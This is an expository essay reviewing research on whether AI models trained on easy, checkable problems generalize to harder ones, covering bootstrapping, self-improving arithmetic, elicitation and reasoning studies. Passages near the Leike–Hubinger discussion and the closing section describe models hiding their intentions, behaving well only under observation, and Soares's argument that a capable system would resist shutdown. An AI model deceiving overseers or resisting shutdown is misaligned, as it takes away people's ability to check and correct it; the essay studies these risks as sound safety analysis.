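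The chain worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. As the difference in size grew, accuracy stopped improving with direct training but kept rising with the chain, and the largest students gained the most.

Suppose, for example, that four models would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if each trained on correct labels. If the fourth model trains directly on the first model's labels, it recovers only 10% of the 60-point gap and scores 26%. If each model instead trains on the previous model's labels, and recovers half the gap between that model's score and the score it would reach with correct labels, the second model scores 30%, the third 45% and the fourth 62.5%.

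Bootstrapping helps only if each short step works well. In preliminary experiments, it brought only small improvements on language benchmarks and none on predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a wider gap between supervisor and student had not reduced the share recovered on those tasks, so there was less reason to divide the gap into steps. On the preference task, students almost never recovered more than 20% even when the gap was small. If every step in the invented example recovered just 10%, the fourth model would finish at 31%. Developers use models of people's preferences to train chatbots, so this failure matters more in practice than the success on chess. Burns and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping is worth investigating but that simple versions will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

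The chess experiment also took small steps only in model size. The puzzles did not get harder from one step to the next, and all of them had known solutions. A chain that went beyond human ability would have to move to harder problems as well.

### Adding one digit at a time

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) increased difficulty in small steps, using arithmetic problems that get harder with every extra digit. Most of their models were tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with 14 million parameters. These models had no pretraining, so they could not have learned anything from human text.

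In the simplest task, the models added numbers written backwards, with the units first, so that they could carry digits as they went. The researchers first trained a model on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without correcting them. After more training, the model answered sums of 18 digits, and so on. In each round, half of the examples came from the newest batch and the rest from earlier ones, including the original correct sums. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though the researchers had given it correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits. With the same method, a model first trained to copy strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of over 120.

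The method broke down on harder tasks. When numbers were written in the usual digit order, performance collapsed after a few rounds. In multiplication, the model started with correct examples of up to five-digit by five-digit problems. After seven rounds, it solved only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems, because its mistakes had entered the training data and later models had learned from them.

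Lee and colleagues dealt with this by filtering the answers in two ways. They threw out any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, because wrong answers tended to leave out digits or steps. They also trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. On problems of five digits by six, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this vote were correct.

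Voting works because models that make different mistakes rarely agree on a wrong answer. Voting may reject most answers, but a computer can generate as many new multiplication problems as it needs. With both voting and the length filter, the models became nearly perfect at multiplying two nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. In ordinary addition, the length filter alone kept accuracy above 98% for numbers up to 70 digits long.

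These are among the strongest results in favour of small steps. They show that a model can go far beyond its correctly labelled examples, provided that each step is short and bad answers don't build up. The models could also generalize further ahead in later rounds, so fewer steps may be needed. Lee and colleagues got from five-by-five to ten-by-ten multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by taking longer steps when the model was ready for them. But they decided when it was ready by checking its accuracy against correct answers, which they acknowledge developers usually won't have.

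Correct answers also helped the researchers choose the filters. Neither filter uses them, but the researchers had to compare the models' outputs with them to discover that wrong answers were usually too short. On problems that nobody can check, developers would have to choose filters without knowing what the mistakes look like.

Lee and colleagues name two further requirements. The first is a way to rank problems by difficulty, so that each new batch is only slightly harder than the last. Arithmetic problems can be ranked by their number of digits, but nobody has an equivalent for mathematics in general or for tasks in ordinary language. The second is that the model can already solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on. Even in multiplication, a model can't do this if its training examples show only final answers without the working, so the step-by-step process can't start.

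### How errors build up

Small losses can compound over any long chain of models. Suppose each model keeps 95% of the correct judgment of the one before, and nothing repairs the losses. After ten steps, about 60% is left. If each model keeps 99%, about 90% is left. A supervisor who looked at any single step would find both chains reliable, but over ten steps the first loses about four times as much as the second.

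Smaller steps help only if the loss per step shrinks faster than the step itself, because halving each step doubles the number of steps. A chain of 10 steps that each keep 95% ends at about 60%. If the steps are halved and each loses half as much, the 20 steps each keep 97.5% and the chain still ends at about 60%. If each loses only a quarter as much, it ends at about 78%. This may be why bootstrapping helped much more in chess, where long gaps were disproportionately harmful, than in other tasks.

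A check between steps can have a much larger effect. Suppose that 95% of a model's labels are correct and that a filter removes four out of every five wrong ones without discarding any correct ones. Of every 100 labels, 95 correct and 1 wrong remain, so the next model trains on labels that are about 99% correct. In the simple calculation, this raises the result after ten steps from about 60% to about 90%. If the filter caught every error, each new model would train only on correct labels, and the number of steps would no longer matter.

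Real training follows this arithmetic only loosely. A model can learn the right rule despite some wrong labels, and the chain for adding reversed numbers succeeded with no filter. When Lee and colleagues inserted wrong answers into that task, the model tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five. But past a certain error rate, performance on the next difficulty level crashed. Errors in one round made the next round's answers worse, which the researchers call an *error avalanche*. A chain can therefore also fail faster than a constant rate of loss would suggest.

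The kind of error matters as well. Wrong answers that resembled the model's own mistakes, which are the kind a chain is most likely to produce, did more damage than random numbers. These answers had a digit missing or slightly off near the end. Instead of recovering, a model became less accurate over later rounds on the 19-digit sums it had got wrong, apparently because it had memorised the wrong answers.

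For this reason, a long chain needs a check at each step that doesn't simply repeat the model's own judgment. Lee and colleagues compared two such checks on mazes, where the model had to find the shortest path between two points. One was a program that checks a path by following it through the maze, which is far easier than finding one. The other was a vote among three models, which worked about as well. For problems whose solutions humans can check but not find, such as open mathematical conjectures, something like the maze program could keep errors from accumulating at each step, however long the chain.

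When people can't check the answers, only substitutes such as voting are left, and these depend on the models making different mistakes. If five models share a misconception, they will agree on it and it will win the vote. Filan raised a related objection to Leike's plan, in which AI assistants help people evaluate stronger systems. If an early assistant learned to write criticism that only *sounded* good, people working with it could reward the same fault in the next assistant. The process might then settle into a state where every check succeeds but the work is still bad. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things researchers had to find out about such methods. He proposed training a deliberately deceptive model to see whether the checks caught it.

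### Whether evidence from weaker models carries over

Leike has become more optimistic about alignment over time, but not because he trusts the trend to continue by itself. In 2023, when he co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, he told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid relying on generalization to unfamiliar kinds of task, because it didn't work very well in neural networks and nobody understood it. He had since come to think researchers could study it directly, and his team had begun to do so.

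Leike gave two examples of how hard it was to predict generalization. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions almost entirely in English, but it also followed them in other languages. ChatGPT's training to refuse certain requests often failed to carry over when users disguised those requests as role play. Leike did not know why one had generalized and the other had not, and he doubted that anyone did. If researchers cannot explain such differences in results they can see, they have little basis for predicting transfer to problems too hard for them to check.

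He therefore wanted to use easy-to-hard generalization alongside other methods. Developers could train one model on easy problems and another with AI-assisted human oversight, then compare the models' answers to hard questions. As with voting, agreement would be reassuring only to the extent that the methods tend to fail in different ways.

Even so, Leike gave some version of his team's plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He was optimistic because training on human feedback had worked better than he expected, language models had already learned a lot about what people value, and researchers could measure their progress. He also thought that judging alignment research was easier than doing it. Above all, he had adopted the more modest goal of aligning a system about as capable as people, which could then take on the harder problem.

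By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic still. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he points to automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to their training fixed some serious faults. But he says this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they no longer can, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust, a problem he calls unsolved.

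Leike argues that people don't have to find out by themselves whether methods that work below human level will also work above it, and he does not claim that success below human level shows they will. People need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They can judge its work because alignment research is their own field. If people are capable of working out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher is too. He expects such a researcher to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way.

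Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, agrees with much of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he thinks this reveals very little about the hard part of the problem because researchers have not yet encountered it. At the time, he thought people could still check any model's work by reading a record of what it did, though an AI assistant sometimes helped with long records.

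His reasoning applies to the argument from trend. Evidence helps people choose between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Researchers should succeed with models they can check whether aligning superhuman systems is fairly easy or is extremely hard because nobody can check such systems. Hubinger compares the possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine and to the Apollo programme, and says that little evidence so far rules out the harder one. Researchers' success in catching misbehaviour is also weak evidence, because the models they caught were bad at hiding it and often stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning. Catching them was little preparation for a model that hides its intentions well.

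Hubinger calls handing the hard problems to automated researchers "a very good plan", but doubts that people can count on it. He agrees with Leike that automation will be gradual, but takes this to mean that people may still be doing much of the research themselves when the hard problems arrive. They also have to align the automated researcher, which might require solving some of those problems first. And a race between developers might not leave the automated researcher enough time to finish. Leike partly concedes the last point, warning that AI research is already speeding itself up and that capabilities may soon improve much faster.

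Their disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Both accept that evidence from models people can check doesn't settle what happens with models they can't. Leike expects capable, trustworthy automated researchers to exist before people have to deal with such models, and Hubinger thinks the models may come first. The experiments on easy training data can't show who is right, because neither the order in which models acquire skills nor the pace of development depends on SGR.

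Even if Leike is right about the timing, the small-steps argument faces another difficulty. He suggests making up for weaknesses in an automated researcher's judgment by having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. In a comment below *Alignment is not solved*, a reader objects that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or a few closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Their replications would then make people more confident in a result without providing much more evidence for it. Hubinger looks for an independent check in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He argues that a more capable model may get better at behaving well under observation, but that there is no similar reason why it should get better at keeping its intentions out of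 its internal processing.

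## Does easy training only bring out what the model already knows?

When Hase and colleagues put ten third-grade science questions in a model's prompt, it answered more college exam questions correctly than it had zero-shot. The third-grade questions contain no college physics, so the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must have come from somewhere else, presumably from textbooks, lecture notes and exam solutions in the pretraining text. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation, the *elicitation hypothesis*, in which easy examples get a model to use knowledge it already has. They think easy data brings out a model's knowledge and skills to much the same extent however hard the test question is, and they do not claim to have taught the model any entirely new skill.

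The hypothesis would explain why SGR was so high. If examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to give, easy ones can do that about as well as hard ones, so training on either produces similar scores. How high those scores are depends on what the model learned in pretraining. An SGR near 100% is therefore evidence that easy examples bring out as much of that knowledge as hard ones do, but it doesn't show how much the model knows.

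### Evidence that the knowledge was already there

A model given examples in its prompt can draw only on its pretraining and the prompt itself. The examples are therefore very unlikely to have taught it college science, but it is unclear what they did instead. They might only have shown it the format, such as picking one of four options.

To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format as the real ones, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, or whether the sky is green when it's sunny. Accuracy on the hard questions varied with the difficulty of the example set, which it should not have done if only format mattered. Across two models and two datasets, the best set beat the others by a statistically significant margin in three of four comparisons. On StrategyQA, hard examples in the correct format did not help Llama-2-70b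 when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Format therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, though it could still explain a good part of it. The result is also slightly at odds with the elicitation hypothesis. If examples bring out knowledge regardless of difficulty, the difficulty of the examples should matter little, but here it had some effect.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of what is true, which should be the same across subjects and difficulty levels. This is plausible because the text a model learns to predict contains many wrong answers, and a correct answer is more likely to come next after ten correct answers in a row.

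Canavan and colleagues provide a cleaner demonstration using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. They trained the probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, the probe ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands above a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The training statements contained no information about malicious code, so the model must already have represented the difference between malicious and safe commands.

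On an 8-billion-parameter model, the same training reached only 67%. Another technique, which used no labels, reached 75% on the same model, so the easy training had also left some of the smaller model's knowledge unused.

Labels that contain mistakes can still help bring out correct answers. Burns and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activity, using correct answers to a range of language tasks, and the probes were right 72% of the time on average. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's labels, probes trained the same way reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. The weaker model's labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the internal activity, which would be surprising if the model could learn only what was in those labels. But the researchers still needed correct answers to train the probes, so the experiment doesn't offer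 a way to extract answers that nobody has.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines how fine-tuning could bring out what a model already knows. The researchers pretrained a model on sequences that paired subjects with their attributes, with grammatical cues that showed which type of attribute came next. The model learned the facts but did poorly when it had to work out the type of attribute from a few examples instead. Fine-tuning on some of the subjects fixed this for the others too. The researchers think fine-tuning taught the model a new way to reach facts it had already stored.

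Fine-tuning brings out little when the model has not stored the facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested this with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do in which every term has an identifier. After fine-tuning on some of the terms, the model gave the right identifier for only about 22 of the 378 terms it had not trained on (5.8%). Before fine-tuning, the researchers had sampled the model's answers with a lot of randomness, and it had produced the right identifier at least once for 40 of those 378 terms. The gains were concentrated in these 40 terms and were negligible for the other 338.

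This is an extreme case, because nobody could work out an arbitrary identifier from other identifiers, whereas a model that has never seen the answer to a mathematics problem may still be able to derive it from what it already knows.

### Memorised answers

In one version of the elicitation hypothesis, the easy examples brought out memorised answers to the test questions. Researchers call this *test contamination*, and Hase and colleagues could not rule it out. One of their models, Qwen-72b, appears to have been trained on StrategyQA questions with written-out reasoning. They recommend that later studies use private test questions, or questions collected after a model's pretraining data.

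If a model has memorised test answers, it can repeat those to college questions as easily as those to third-grade ones, so transfer would seem to depend very little on difficulty. Memorisation can't explain everything, since Llama-2-70b still got about 43% of the MMLU questions wrong with examples in its prompt. But those examples raised its accuracy by only about nine percentage points, so a modest number of memorised answers could account for much of the gain.

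### Pretraining leakage

A new exam with unpublished questions would rule out memorised answers, but not a broader problem that Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. A new college physics question still relies on laws and methods that people have explained many times in writing, so the model has trained on text in which people do the same kind of task at the level the test requires. For example, Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the GPT-4 models' pretraining data contained questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their science datasets.

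Burns and colleagues warn that human-level ability may be artificially easy to bring out. A model that learns to predict experts' writing gets direct practice at producing expert answers, but it can't get the same practice at superhuman answers, because nobody has written any. If a model acquires superhuman abilities, it may do so indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues call such abilities *latent* and expect them to be harder to bring out than abilities demonstrated in the model's training text. If they are right, results on problems with known answers overstate how well the same training would work on problems without known answers.

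They also conjecture that leakage improves the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, since prompting may work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in ordinary text. They had not tested this. If this is true, it matters a great deal for Hase and colleagues' main results, which come from prompting.

Leakage is a reason to distrust the extrapolation from school grades. College questions are much harder than third-grade questions, but people have written down the answers to both, usually with explanations. A model that gets better at college questions after easy training may only be getting better at using what people have already explained. For an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, the pretraining text contains a lot of related mathematics but no proof.

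Burns and colleagues tried to remove the leakage in an experiment with images. The student models came from DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels, so their training included no examples of naming what a picture shows. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older, weaker image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each student's representations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures.

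| Student model | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap (DINO ResNet50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger gap (DINO ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than their supervisor, so supervision can bring out an ability that no one had demonstrated to the model. This answers part of the objection. But the students sorted pictures into categories that people invented and can recognise, and the labels were flawed rather than easy, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that no person has.

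### Knowledge that no person has

Defenders of elicitation can reply that a model may know things nobody has written down. Pretraining rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it predict text, even one that no person has noticed. A model also learns from far more text than anyone could read. Suppose 200 case reports each mention a faint sign of the same drug interaction, and no doctor has read more than three of them. A model that learned from all 200 might predict the interaction even though none of the reports describes it.

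The most direct test of this idea is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The posts came from a public collection in which bloggers had reported their own gender. The researchers chose this task because models are already much better at it than people, and they wanted to see whether they could bring out that ability without human judgment.

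Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no labels known to be correct. The model starts with a few randomly labelled examples and labels more one at a time, sometimes revising earlier labels. The algorithm favours sets of labels in which the model can confidently predict each label from the others. It also corrects contradictions, such as labelling post A as more likely than post B to be written by a man, and also B as more likely than A. The researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

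For comparison, they hired five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. These annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model reached 79.7% with ICM and 80.5% with correct labels, so ICM brought out nearly as much ability as correct labels did. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels, which were only 53.8% accurate on the training examples, did not bring out its full ability.

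A sample of 100 pairs leaves a margin of error of up to about ten points on the human score, which isn't enough to close the gap. A bigger problem is that beating five freelancers who read posts without statistical tools is weak evidence of "superhuman" ability. The posts come from a 2006 study of how age and gender affect blogging, so researchers may already have known some of the patterns the model used, and its pretraining text may even have described them. The task was too hard for the available labellers, but it was still one that humans could solve or check. Wen and colleagues could measure 80% because the bloggers had recorded the answers.

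They could not inspect Llama's pretraining data for contamination either. As partial reassurance, they note that the original models scored close to chance on several of their other benchmarks without examples in the prompt. But a low zero-shot score is compatible with contamination, because a model that needs elicitation to show what it knows may also need it to show what it has memorised.

The experiment shows that a model can make a statistical judgment better than ordinary readers, and that researchers can bring out this ability without anyone supplying the answers. It doesn't show that a model can make a discovery that takes many steps. Guessing a blogger's gender means adding up many weak clues, and the guess can be right even if the model misreads several of them, whereas one wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything after it. Wen and colleagues also didn't test easy-to-hard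 training on the blog posts, so their result is better evidence that such knowledge exists than that easy labels would bring it out.

### When the model has a different concept in mind

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could detect the word "sun", but nothing connected the word with the quality of a poem. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are *salient*, meaning that the model readily applies them to the task.

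Easy training has an advantage here, because a few labelled pairs of poems could have revealed the preference. But labels help only if they distinguish the intended concept from others that fit the same examples. Canavan and colleagues tested how much a competing feature interferes with several techniques, including the probe trained on number comparisons. They used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most techniques fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than five points for most of them, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers attribute this to agreement being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. As with the political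 statements, they could detect the interference only because they had the correct labels.

### What more training can add

Elicitation can't take a model beyond its latent ability. Wen and colleagues found signs of this limit when they trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, including those trained with the unsupervised method. The one trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels reached 66%, so the human labels provided something that the model's own labels did not.

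The amount of training also matters. In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues studied why ICM works. With about 2,000 training examples, as in the original experiments, unsupervised labels worked about as well as correct ones. With about 30,000, correct labels worked better. They attribute this to larger training runs teaching the model something new as well as bringing out what it already knows.

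The claim that training *only* brings out what the model already knows is therefore most convincing when training uses a handful of examples, and less so for the much larger runs that developers can afford. Any new skills learned in those larger runs could help the case for easy training if they also apply to harder problems. The chess experiment is a reason not to assume they do, since training on easy puzzles brought no improvement on the hardest ones. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise report that training on easy data works less well in practice when the hard data are different enough from the easy data.

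If easy training mainly brings out what a model already knows, it will help with a problem beyond human ability only if the model has the knowledge or skill to solve it and the training gets the model to use that ability and report the result. The first condition depends on what the model learns from pretraining and any later training, and SGR is relevant only to the second.

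## Do the hardest problems need reasoning that easy problems cannot teach?

A problem can be harder than another because it takes more steps, or because it needs an idea that the other doesn't. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes it harder in the first way. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. But one short rule generates every move, so a person who has understood the three-disk puzzle can solve the ten-disk one by applying the same rule for longer.

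The equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 is hard for the other reason. Suppose a student has practised on equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. The rational root theorem gives a short list of fractions and whole numbers that could solve it, and trying them one by one finds the solutions 3, 5 and −4/9. This method fails on the first equation because no fraction or whole number solves it. The student would instead need to replace x with t − 2/t, a step that nothing in the practice equations suggests. Most of the terms then cancel and leave a quadratic equation in t⁵, which is easy to solve.

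Sceptics of extrapolation argue that good transfer from easy problems to ones with more steps is no evidence of transfer to problems that need an idea absent from every easier problem. Extra digits in a sum mostly add steps, and higher school grades may often do the same. But experts have usually tried the methods they know on open research problems without success, so these problems are more likely than exam questions to need a different method.

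### When problems only get longer

Models can fail even when a harder problem only requires more steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, whose size they could increase without changing the rules. Accuracy eventually fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Even putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

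Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the researchers scored models as failing on those larger versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

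Lawsen's own figures weaken part of his case. He estimated that the models had room to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. He suggests that they estimated their limits wrongly and stopped too soon.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still struggled at around eight disks. But on River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had far more difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, apparently because so few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model, even when the rules stay the same.

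The original collapse was thus partly an artefact of the tests and partly real. The real part may come partly from small errors that compound, as they can along a chain of models. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of its *tokens* (words or pieces of words) right has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 of them without a mistake, but less than a 0.005% chance at 99.9%. He notes that *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) presented this kind of argument as a fundamental limit on language models.

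The calculation assumes that a model has to do every step itself and can't recover from a mistake. Models can now write and run code, which removes much of this difficulty. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems that required more and more reasoning steps. Without tools, both still collapsed on the longest problems, but letting them run code greatly reduced the collapse.

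Length is still an obstacle for newer models on tasks that a short program can't finish. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated scientific discovery. A strong model solved most of the short tasks but only 8 of 14 tasks with eight stages, while the benchmark's reference solver solved 13. In preliminary tests of even longer tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol kept rederiving facts it had forgotten until its budget ran out, or recorded early measurements too imprecisely to use later. These are failures of memory and planning, and they don't show that the model lacked an idea it needed.

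Researchers have to separate whether a model can find the right idea from whether it can carry that idea out. *LEAD* (2026) tests execution alone by giving models the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles. Testing whether a model can find the idea is harder, because researchers need short problems that call for an unfamiliar method.

### Extending, combining and replacing a method

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a set of mathematics problems for this purpose. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who trained reward models on competition problems.) They borrowed three categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity. *Exploratory* generalization means applying a known method to a more complex problem of the same type. *Compositional* generalization means combining methods the model learned separately. *Transformative* generalization means replacing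 the familiar method with a different one, as the fifth-degree equation above requires.

For each category, they used the reinforcement learning method GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems, then tested it on problems of the new kind.

| Generalization | Example of training problems | Example of a test problem | Change in accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
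| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Count them in a twelve-sided figure | +8 points in geometry, +53 in logic puzzles |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; solve a polynomial equation | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | None on this pair; small gains on most others |
| Transformative | Solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 | Little or none in most cases; accuracy often 0% |

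Even the exploratory gains faded as problems got harder. On greatest common divisor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, and adding levels 3 and 4 to the training made no difference. The compositional result is more striking because the model had learned the separate skills well. In one case, training improved its accuracy on one of the two skills by nearly 70 percentage points, but it still struggled with problems that needed both.

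In one transformative test, the model had to find the rank of a matrix, a measure of how many of its rows are independent. Before training, it solved 70% of the test problems, which were meant to require an unfamiliar approach. Training on ordinary rank problems raised its accuracy on those by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the test problems by 30. Sun, Hu and colleagues think the training strengthened the usual method at the expense of alternatives. If that happened more generally, training on easy problems could make a model worse at problems that need a new idea.

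These results support the sceptics' distinction, but they come from a small model and only 1,000 training problems. They are weak evidence about what a much larger model would do after long training on a wide range of problems.

### Learning a method the model lacked

An obvious explanation for the transformative failures is that reinforcement learning can only make a model use its existing methods more often. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DELTA, a collection of programming problems. Yiyou Sun led both this study and the work on OMEGA.

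Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes containing a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

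Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because no attempt succeeded and so there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such sudden improvement after a long plateau *grokking*.

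The experiment is good evidence that training can do more than bring out what a model already does. It is much weaker evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, because the model practised on the same kind of puzzle it was tested on, and a program checked every attempt. In another version, the model first practised on easier puzzles. This worked when the easier puzzles also involved matching patterns, but not when they involved reading the colours as numbers, although the two sets were about equally difficult. Even the successful version ended with training on the target puzzles. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

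A separate experiment did test transfer, by training the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only the simplest scenes. It solved 70% to 85% of new problems at that level, 50% to 75% at the next, 15% to 50% at the one after that, and under 10% at the hardest level tested.

Combinations went much better than in OMEGA. For example, after practising separately on scenes with several containers and scenes with several balls, the model could handle both at once. It succeeded on such combinations 60% to 70% of the time, compared with almost never before training. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a model can merge parts of a program without inventing a new line of reasoning, but often needs one to combine mathematical methods. Success stayed near zero, however, in scenes with qualitatively different behaviour, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

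### An old method in an unfamiliar form

A model may fail to solve a problem that needs no new method and no extra steps, because it doesn't recognise that a method it knows applies. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* tests this with planning problems written in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code. For example, a cook making a salad spends 30 minutes preparing the vegetables, 10 minutes making the dressing and 5 minutes putting them together. The first two steps can happen at the same time, so the salad takes 35 minutes. The same procedure, finding the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, solves all three versions.

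Practice on small problems helped with larger ones, but training on graphs did not reliably help with the same problems in words. After training on graphs alone, a model with 1.5 billion parameters tended to add up all the times instead of treating the story as a graph. For the salad, this would give 45 minutes.

The graph training still helped once the model had practiced on word problems. Forty training steps on graphs followed by 40 on word problems brought accuracy on word problems to 78%, compared with 70% after 80 steps on word problems alone. The model had apparently learned something general from the graphs but needed examples in the new form before it could apply what it had learned. People could not provide such examples for an open problem if they did not know which form would make it solvable.

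The researchers trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, because larger ones already did reasonably well on the task. So larger models may be able to overcome this barrier.

### Are new ideas mostly combinations of old ones?

Critics of the sceptics' view reply that new ideas are often new combinations of old ones. Sun, Hu and colleagues themselves describe Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as a combination of existing skills from several areas of geometry. The conjecture is the only Millennium Prize Problem that anyone has solved. If its proof counts as a combination, a model might solve other great problems without an entirely new kind of idea.

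That makes compositional generalization more important than the transformative kind, and the evidence on it is mixed. Models did poorly at it on OMEGA's mathematics problems but well on DELTA's programming problems. The tests also make combining skills easier than it is in research, because the model has just practised the two skills it needs. A mathematician has to pick them out of everything mathematicians know, and noticing that two distant methods belong together may itself be the new idea.

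Critics can also point to supposed barriers that models later overcame. Small errors no longer ruin every long calculation, because a model can write a program to do the arithmetic. Reinforcement learning took a model from solving none of the Manufactoria puzzles to solving nearly 100% of them, and models have begun to solve open mathematical problems.

This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it doesn't show that models can come up with missing ideas, because long calculations were a barrier of the "more steps" kind. Expecting the next barrier to fall because earlier ones did is also an extrapolation.

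### What if ability transfers and honesty does not?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has almost the opposite worry. He expects a system's abilities to carry over very well to situations far from its training, including ones that let it reshape the world, but he doesn't expect the good behaviour people trained into it to carry over in the same way. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

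His reason is that the same habits of accurate and useful thinking help with many different tasks, so a system that learns enough tasks becomes generally capable. Nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones people intended. Worse, a capable system has reason to resist some of the restraints people trained into it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody shuts the system down.

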